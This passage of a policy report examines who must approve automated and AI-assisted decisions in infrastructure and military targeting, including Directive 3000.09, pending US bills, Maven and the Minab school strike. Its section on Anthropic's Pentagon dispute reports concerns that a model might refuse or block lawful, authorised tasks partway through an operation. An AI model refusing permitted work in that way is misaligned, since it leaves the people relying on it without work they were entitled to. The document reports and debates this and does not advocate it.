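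Positive train control (PTC) and collision avoidance both give a machine's decision priority over a person's. PTC stops a train whatever the engineer wants. In most cockpits, the collision-avoidance system only advises and a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, although some newer Airbus autopilots can fly it. Both systems do a narrow job with little time to spare, and regulators approved their logic in advance. The case for giving the same priority to an AI system that recommended which pipeline valves to close during an unfamiliar emergency would be much weaker.

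### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as valves, pumps and breakers. In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives advice on using AI in these systems. The agencies include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and the Netherlands.

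The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, and how it would affect data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance, testing and clear responsibility for the AI.
4. Build in oversight and a safe way for the AI to fail.

CISA and its partners give stricter advice on human control than most of the binding rules do. They tell companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the company's existing process for approving changes. AI that directly controls equipment needs more caution, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. The agencies suggest safety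 thresholds and readings from separate sensors as points where a person can step in.

Those intervention points don't necessarily amount to a human in the loop, although the guidance describes them that way. If a water plant's AI raises the chlorine dose by itself and calls an operator only when the dose passes a threshold, nobody has approved the smaller increases. The guidance also leaves open whether the machine must wait for an answer, as does NERC's advice that grid operators have "the final input".

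Other recommendations would help a person check the AI's work. Companies should train staff to compare its output with independent evidence, such as vibration sensor readings or what they can see and hear. They should also know how many false alarms it raises for each correct one. Suppose 5 of a company's 500 pumps will fail next month, and a model detects 4 of them but also wrongly flags only 2% of the healthy pumps. The maintenance team would receive about 14 warnings, of which only 4 would be correct. A supervisor who approved every replacement would have about 10 healthy pumps removed.

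The agencies also recommend logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. This would help with the gap in the grid's access rules, which don't specify what kind of user an AI agent is. They also recommend sending data out to the AI without giving it lasting access back into the control network. This protects better than a policy telling staff to review the AI's proposals, because the AI can't operate equipment it can't reach. However, it would also rule out many of the uses that suppliers want to sell.

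The guidance ends with a disclaimer that it imposes no requirements and that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". A regulator, insurer or customer could still turn parts of it into conditions. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed the guidance on to water utilities the day after publication. These utilities may have the most to gain from such advice, because their federal certification guidelines are so vague about automation.

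### Certificates are common and approvals are rare

| Sector | Who must approve a particular action? | Who checks? | What can machines do alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | Whoever the company's procedures name | PHMSA or a state agency | Stop pumps, relieve pressure and close some valves |
| Drinking water | Federal guidelines name nobody, and state rules vary | States, under pressure from the EPA | Adjust doses and run pumps |
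| Railways | A dispatcher or signal must authorise entry to main track | The FRA | Brake a train against the engineer's wishes |
| Air traffic | Air traffic control must clear a change from an existing clearance | The FAA or a European national authority | Tell a pilot to leave a clearance |

These rules mostly set out who is qualified and who is responsible, as the grid's rules do. The rules for railways and air traffic control come closest to requiring approval for each action, probably because two vehicles can't safely occupy the same space at once, so someone has to decide which goes first. A pipeline or water company usually controls its own equipment, so regulators have left more decisions to its managers.

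The binding rules for the four sectors don't mention AI. The EU's AI Act covers some AI safety components in critical infrastructure, but an American pipeline company could give AI control of a valve largely by rewriting its own procedures. PHMSA's inspectors could then check whether the company had followed those procedures.

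## Who must approve the use of military force, and which of those duties are law?

Like pipeline companies, armed forces write most of their own rules on who may approve what. The law of war limits what American forces may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept, but it doesn't specify which officer must approve each strike. Approval duties are set out in orders, which the people who issue them can change.

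Statutes regulate going to war more than they regulate individual strikes. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours and normally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the fighting. Another statute sets the top of the chain of command, which runs from the president through the defence secretary to the senior commanders for each region or function.

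### A lorry beside a row of houses

Suppose an American drone crew watching a village at night sees several men load what look like rockets onto a lorry and park it beside a row of houses. Before anyone can attack the lorry, the crew's superiors need to know whether the attack is allowed under their rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues standing rules, and commanders add to them for a particular campaign. The rules preserve the right of self-defence, so a unit under fire can shoot back without asking headquarters.

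The crew and its intelligence analysts must also make a positive identification, which usually means reasonable certainty that the lorry is a legitimate military target. They might compare the video with an intercepted phone call or an informant's report. Reasonable certainty is not defined as a percentage, so two careful officers could disagree about the same footage.

Planners then estimate the collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and their property. As a simplified example, suppose two people sleep in every 1,000 square metres of the village. A bomb that endangers everyone within 70 metres covers about 15,400 square metres, an area containing about 31 people. A small missile with a danger radius of 20 metres covers about 1,260 square metres, containing two to three people. The military's actual method also accounts for the buildings, the time of day and how the weapon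 explodes.

A commander with authority over that kind of target decides whether to attack. If the estimate exceeds the limit in the commander's orders, the commander can choose a smaller weapon, wait for the lorry to move or ask a more senior officer for approval. A military lawyer normally advises on whether the attack would be lawful. A commander who rejects the advice hasn't necessarily broken a rule, but the advice could be used as evidence against the commander if the strike turned out to be unlawful.

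| Step | Main source of the duty | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military targets, without excessive harm to civilians | Law of war | Prosecution for a war crime or under military law |
| Follow the rules of engagement, including positive identification | Orders | Court-martial, reprimand or removal from command |
| Get approval from a commander with authority | Orders | The same |
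| Estimate collateral damage | Orders and a military instruction | The same |
| Make legal advice available | Defense Department policy | Usually administrative action |

A statute, the Uniform Code of Military Justice, makes it a crime to disobey lawful orders. A soldier who violates a lawful general order can face up to two years in confinement and a dishonourable discharge. A rule about who must approve a strike can therefore bind a named person and carry a penalty even though Congress didn't write it. Compliance is hard to check because the evidence is often secret and the investigators usually belong to the same armed forces.

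In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a different building, but their equipment directed them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. Military investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The armed forces disciplined 16 people, with measures including reprimands and suspension, but prosecuted none, because the investigators concluded that nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

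Approval from higher up doesn't necessarily mean a stricter check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, the New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and he had approved them all. Staff may have brought him only well-justified proposals, or he may have approved them without much scrutiny.

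### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, mainly governs which autonomous weapons troops may have, while orders on strikes govern the use of a weapon. The directive's central clause requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

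The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but some of its design duties are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Nobody can contact the missile in Horowitz's example after launch, so in that case it would have to stop.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

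| Category | Who selects the target? | Example | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot chose | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while a person can intervene | The Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | A drone that searches a valley for a type of tank | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

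Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Their software may find, track and rank possible targets, and time the shot, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank doesn't count as a group. An operator who sends a drone after four tanks on the screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the order is to attack any tank of a given model in the valley, the weapon is autonomous.

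Before development begins, the senior officials require a preliminary legal review and check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. Before troops get the weapon, the officials look for results from realistic tests and proof that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can take a weapon outside its approval and trigger a new review. That rule could matter a great deal for AI, because developers may retrain a model several times a year and someone has to judge which versions are substantially different.

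The exemption for supervised weapons covers defending bases, crewed vehicles and ships, and some uncrewed ones, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so a commander who wanted a base's defensive gun to select approaching soldiers by itself would need senior approval first.

The directive doesn't cover some systems, including cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that isn't a weapon. Software that only gives a commander a list of proposed targets probably wouldn't count as a weapon, although the directive might still cover the weapon that attacks those targets. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it wouldn't apply to an armed drone that the CIA operated.

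The urgent-need waiver lifts the requirement for senior review, but the clauses on human judgment, testing and legal review still apply. The directive doesn't attach a penalty to any of these clauses. The Pentagon doesn't publish a list of the weapons it has approved, but a 2024 law requires periodic reports to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

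### Why the directive lets a machine choose

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Requiring a person to approve every target would prohibit such weapons. The directive provides a way to approve them, so it can't be a general requirement for a human in the loop.

The American government defended this approach in a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation, so the meaning of "appropriate" should be flexible. On this view, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where to use a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. The Phalanx gun's automatic mode is an example, since the ship might be sunk if the gun had to wait for a sailor to approve each shot.

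Critics reply that a flexible standard can permit almost anything. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued in 2023 that the policy was no substitute for a legal requirement of meaningful human control. Their objection is strongest when applied to operators. A reviewer can refuse to approve a badly tested weapon, but the directive sets no minimum level of judgment for operators, so even an investigator with a complete log of a strike would struggle to show that the operator had used too little.

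Just Security takes a position between the two and argues that the directive's definitions need an update but not an overhaul.

### The overdue revision

The Pentagon said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating. President Trump signed the memorandum with the 90-day deadline, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on 5 June, so the deadline fell on 3 September. The memorandum also requires a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. No new version of the directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide. If the Pentagon changes the directive, the law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days, but the committees don't have to consent.

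The memorandum aims to get AI to the armed forces faster. It also revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The Pentagon had approved its revised targeting doctrine in April, two months before the memorandum. NDTV reports that the doctrine suggests the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't provide any. Because the only public edition dates from 2018, outsiders can't easily check the Pentagon's assurance about keeping a human in the loop against the procedures.

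Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also changed the incentives for people who approve counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo he signed on 28 September, in which he set a ten-day target for legal reviews and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy in November. The memo didn't alter the rules on using these weapons in operations. It kept the approvals but made refusing a request more trouble than approving it. That may be sensible when drones are attacking a base, but it also makes an approval weaker evidence that someone examined the weapon carefully.

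### The Senate's attempt to write a statute

Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, proposed laws on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2026. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had a proposal, and Senator Mark Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, included limits on AI in nuclear targeting.

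The Senate Armed Services Committee mostly followed a different bill, which Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted their text into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, along with substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. The result was less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. It would ban using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

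For other weapons, the committee's text would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including its review process and its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". To meet that requirement, a weapon would have to let operators supervise it, stop it and take manual control, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

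These records could be the most useful part of the text, because an investigator could see what the software had recommended or chosen. A grid auditor usually sees only what the operator ordered. But the power to supervise and stop a weapon is an override, and none of the features requires a person to approve a target before the weapon attacks. Read literally, the duty to let an operator stop the weapon might be hard to meet for a missile that loses contact after launch, which the current directive allows if the missile stays within its limits.

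A statute would be harder to undo than the directive, but enforcing it would still depend on people with the time and money to check compliance. The committee wanted the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. The text also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was hardly an attempt to stop autonomous weapons.

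The bill has stalled. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives the sequence:

- The Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 and reported it on 15 June.
- On 14 July an attempt to begin debate in the full Senate failed by 50 votes to 46.
- On 22 July the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212.

Committee staff then began negotiating a compromise, and in late November Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the committees' leaders were still working on it. Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, which puts Reed in line to chair the Senate committee, so the text has a good chance of returning even if it fails this year. Trump could still veto it.

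One of the negotiators' unresolved differences is a Senate proposal for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, but the Pentagon is already moving ahead with its own plan. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and on 2 December *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had received deadlines for setting it up.

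### Can a supplier's contract impose the rule?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to limit military uses by contract. It signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

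Anthropic's condition on weapons would have indirectly required human authorisation, because the Pentagon could have used Claude in an attack only if a person still made some of the decisions. The company argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. There is also a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, since a supplier isn't accountable to voters and a commander can't plan an operation around a model that might refuse a lawful task partway through.

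After negotiations failed, the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government used two statutes, which led to two court cases. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one designation unlawful and ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly.

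On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The government had by then dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

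Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her distinction seems important because a hidden fault could surprise troops in battle, whereas a buyer who knows about a restriction can choose another supplier. The majority in effect answered that an open restriction can still make a system unreliable.

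On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

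A win for Anthropic would protect it from one penalty for insisting on its terms, but wouldn't force the Pentagon to accept them. Trump's June memorandum has made such terms harder for any supplier to obtain, because it tells officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The memorandum also requires companies to get approval before they disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House statement reported in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026).

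A contractual limit would also have been hard to enforce. Anthropic couldn't have checked compliance without access to records of military operations, many of them secret, and its main remedy would have been to stop supplying the model. Restrictions built into the model don't require an audit, but their effectiveness depends on how well the model can identify what it is being used for.

### Britain and the UN talks

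British commanders also work under rules of engagement, but treaties impose more of their duties. Britain has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a protocol the United States signed but never ratified. Its Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Article 36 requires Britain to review the legality of new weapons. Unlike the United States, Britain also belongs to the International Criminal Court.

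Article 57 assumes that somebody decides on an attack, but doesn't define how specific that decision must be. An officer who sends a drone to find tanks in a valley has arguably decided on an attack without approving any particular target.

British policy on this point is close to the American directive. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry also said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. That commitment sounds stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, but what it rules out depends on what "fully autonomous" means. A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but it declined.

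States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026, but didn't decide whether it would be a treaty. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulating the rest.

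The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support. The UN General Assembly can vote instead. In December 2024, 166 states, including Britain and the United States, voted for a resolution calling for further talks in New York, and three voted against. The United States and Russia both voted against the following year's resolution. The Assembly could also vote to start treaty negotiations, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

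## What does a commander's approval amount to when AI proposes the targets?

Most rules on autonomous weapons don't apply to software that proposes targets, because the software doesn't fire anything and a person still approves each attack. When an officer picks a building from a list, Directive 3000.09 requires no senior review of the strike, even if software found the building, ranked it first and suggested the missile. The strike needs only the same approval as any other strike.

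The requirement that a commander approve targets dates from when analysts assembled each one by hand, and a commander with doubts could ask the analyst who had done the work.

### From a satellite image to an order

A target begins as data from satellites, drones, intercepted calls and informants. Someone has to notice something military in the data, work out what the place is and who uses it, and record the findings. For fixed sites in Iran, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) did much of this years before the 2026 war and passed the results to Central Command, the headquarters that ran the American campaign. For each operation, staff then nominate targets, rank them, match each with a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander approves or rejects the result.

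The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for spotting objects in drone video. The system now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

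| Step | What people traditionally do | What AI now does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Watch video and compare images | Marks possible threats |
| Identify | Decide what a site is and enter it in a database | Brings sources together, though the central database still relies heavily on manual entry |
| Nominate and rank | Draw up a list | Suggests targets and their priority |
| Choose a weapon | Compare ranges, warheads and available units | Suggests a match |
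| Re-check | Look at recent images and other sources | Can flag inconsistencies, using tools that Palantir added during 2026 |
| Approve | A commander decides | Nothing |

The re-check is the weakest step. American doctrine includes target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as optional. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to consult the agency that supplies satellite imagery. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, points out that this agency also uses Maven. An officer who wanted a second opinion on a target Maven had proposed could therefore be shown material the same software had processed.

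### A target every 86 seconds

Central Command first acknowledged using Maven for particular strikes in February 2024, after American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Its chief technology officer said computer vision had helped locate possible threats, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours of the war's start on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds. If ten commanders had shared the approvals equally and worked without a break, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. That pace left little time to reconsider targets once the attack had started. It doesn't show that anyone rushed, because Central Command had reviewed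 targets before the war and the actual review times aren't public.

In earlier wars, staff could spend hours drawing up a proposed target list and checking that each target served the operation's aims. People familiar with a Pentagon review told Bloomberg that Maven had helped reduce much of this work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

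It is much less clear whether the software makes targeting more accurate. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data reported in 2024, in which Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The software has changed since, and a person working with it might do better than either alone. But an analyst who accepted every suggestion would do no better than the software.

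*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against confident claims that AI protects civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the harm, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and then attacked more often.

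### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known dispute about review times concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an account based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to their account, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and had an error rate of about 10%, and officers approved a name after about 20 seconds.

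The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It rejected the reported figures as "baseless in fact" and said its systems helped human analysts without replacing them. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, includes both sides' accounts.

If the reported figures were right, the list would have included about 3,700 people by mistake, and one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The Cove argues that the exact numbers don't affect the main point, because any army using such lists needs a written procedure for approving them. The procedure would be needed either way, but The Cove's contrasting example, a list of 3,700 names with a 1% error rate, would contain 37 mistakes. Outsiders can't tell which figures are closer to the truth without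 the army's records.

Twenty seconds is also too little time for an officer to find most of the errors. The officer can check that the name matches the file, but discovering that a man has been confused with his cousin would take a phone call or surveillance of the house.

The main evidence for Ukraine is the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, who told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Military Times reports her claim but gives no data to support it. A faster decision isn't necessarily worse, since a rocket launcher may drive away soon after it fires, but it gives a crew less time to notice that a vehicle is an ambulance.

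### What investigators have established about Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children, while other counts are as high as about 175. American military investigators concluded early on that US forces were probably responsible.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces. By about 2016 a wall separated it from the base, and satellite images later showed public entrances and a sports field. But the DIA coding that Central Command received still labelled the building a military target, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer. The Decoder, citing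 the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. It adds that staff had reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

The mistake therefore seems to have started with people. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, as Gizmodo reported. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that former military officials and others thought AI would probably not have made the error.

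In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account from officials who knew of the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said the causes included too much reliance on AI, old imagery, a rushed schedule and cuts to civilian-protection staff. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their claim that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

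These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database, and others may have taken the lack of a warning from the software as a sign that the entry was right. Grid operators in Ohio made a similar mistake in 2003 when their alarm software had stopped working, although nobody has reported that Maven broke down. If the officials are right, some staff thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence, while Palantir considered that the government's job.

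Several important facts remain unknown:

- Whether Maven or any AI model nominated the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the version of Claude built into Maven.
- Whether anyone carried out the optional vetting.
- Who approved the target, what they saw and how long they took.

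The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also stresses that no available reporting shows that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. The Pentagon hasn't released its findings, so even the claim about over-reliance depends on anonymous officials. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. Its report isn't binding, and the White House dismissed it.

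### "The approval button alone"

Mysyshyn was one of five witnesses at the September hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can't advance legislation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. In her view, the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International added that when AI speeds up an attack, it becomes hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised judgment.

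Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, was more concerned with how the software works. A small change in a statistical model's input can greatly change its output, and investigators may not be able to reconstruct why a complex system recommended a particular target. He therefore thought that a system's degree of autonomy was only part of the problem. A less automated tool that nobody can audit might deserve more suspicion than a highly automated one whose rules an engineer can read.

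The witness list on the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* page includes nobody from the Pentagon, so the military's case has to come from elsewhere. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI helps his staff process huge quantities of information while people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement addresses the charge that machines decide, but not the question raised by Mysyshyn, who accepted that a person makes the final decision and asked what that person could know.

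The argument that AI can reduce error is stronger. People missed the wall, the entrances and the sports field at Minab for years, and software that compared old images with new ones might have found them in seconds. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another witness, agreed that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies, but didn't say how many they had found or missed.

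American forces also made terrible mistakes before they had such tools. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan in which the military misidentified and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. She argues that the Pentagon should answer for preventable errors, whatever software it used. That is a good reason not to let AI become an excuse, but to prevent the next error, investigators still need to know what the software did.

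### Would a second source have saved the school?

Three Democrats and a Republican in the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act on 16 July 2026. The bill would apply to any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". It doesn't define the latter phrase, which could cover software that recommends targets. It would exempt missile defences and similar systems that intercept incoming weapons.

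The bill would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. For intentionally lethal uses, it would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because these are alternatives, oversight alone would be enough, and nobody would necessarily have to approve a target before an attack. One supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) warned of "rubber-stamp approvals", but the bill sets no minimum time or information for an approval.

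Its most original provision would, for five years, require a commander or operator to verify each target "using a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) summarised this as a check against a non-AI source, but the provision's wording is looser. A report that an AI wrote and an analyst edited isn't exclusively AI-generated. One could even read the limit as applying only to "data", in which case any secondary source would do.

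Minab is a good test of the bill. The official target database relied heavily on manual entry and listed the site as military. The satellite images were about seven years old, but they were real photographs. An officer could have compared Maven's recommendation with either source, found that they agreed, and complied with the bill. If Maven had used the same database, comparing its recommendation with the database would only have checked a copy against the original.

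To catch this kind of error, the second source has to be independent and recent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated database entries. Checking the targets against the database would catch none of the 20. An analyst who looks at new images and recognises a change of use four times out of five would catch 16. At 15 minutes per target, checking all 1,000 would take 250 hours, or about 31 analysts working one eight-hour shift. That is feasible before a planned war, but it would be much harder for targets that appear during the fighting, when a commander may have only a few minutes.

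The internet may have been the best second source for Minab, since the school had its own website. Software could run such searches for every target on a list, and some targeting experts want targets automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps. The bill wouldn't forbid this, but a commander who relied entirely on an AI's answer might not have met the duty. A more useful rule would set a maximum age for the evidence and require a source that hadn't supplied the original recommendation, whether or not AI had helped to read that source.

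The bill attaches no penalty to a breach. It would require one report to Congress after a year, covering the Pentagon's procedures and how far they had delayed or prevented the use of force. The report wouldn't have to include how many wrong targets the checks had caught. Congress would need that number before deciding whether five years was long enough. The bill, which the House referred to its Armed Services Committee, faces the same January deadline as the defence bills.

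### What a reviewer could look at afterwards

A strike leaves orders, messages, video and logs, most of them secret. Congress receives an annual report on civilian casualties under section 1057 of a defence authorisation act. The report covers investigations and efforts to reduce harm, but the Pentagon doesn't have to state whether AI contributed to an incident. Klasing proposed adding that information. Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had correctly identified the intended targets, which would produce the error rates this debate lacks.

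Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would go further by requiring detailed records of how the military made decisions and selected targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. Without waiting for a law, a unit could record the details The Cove suggests: the name of the model, its confidence score, the evidence that staff checked and any doubts about the training data. It could also record the date of the newest image and the time the commander opened the file, both of which an investigator of Minab would want.

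Someone also has to review the records, and the Pentagon has been losing the people who did. In 2022 it adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported that the department had not fully met any of the 11 by the September 2025 deadline, although it had mostly completed seven by that February. Then officials proposed cutting the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped anyway:

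- The senior steering committee had not met since December 2024.
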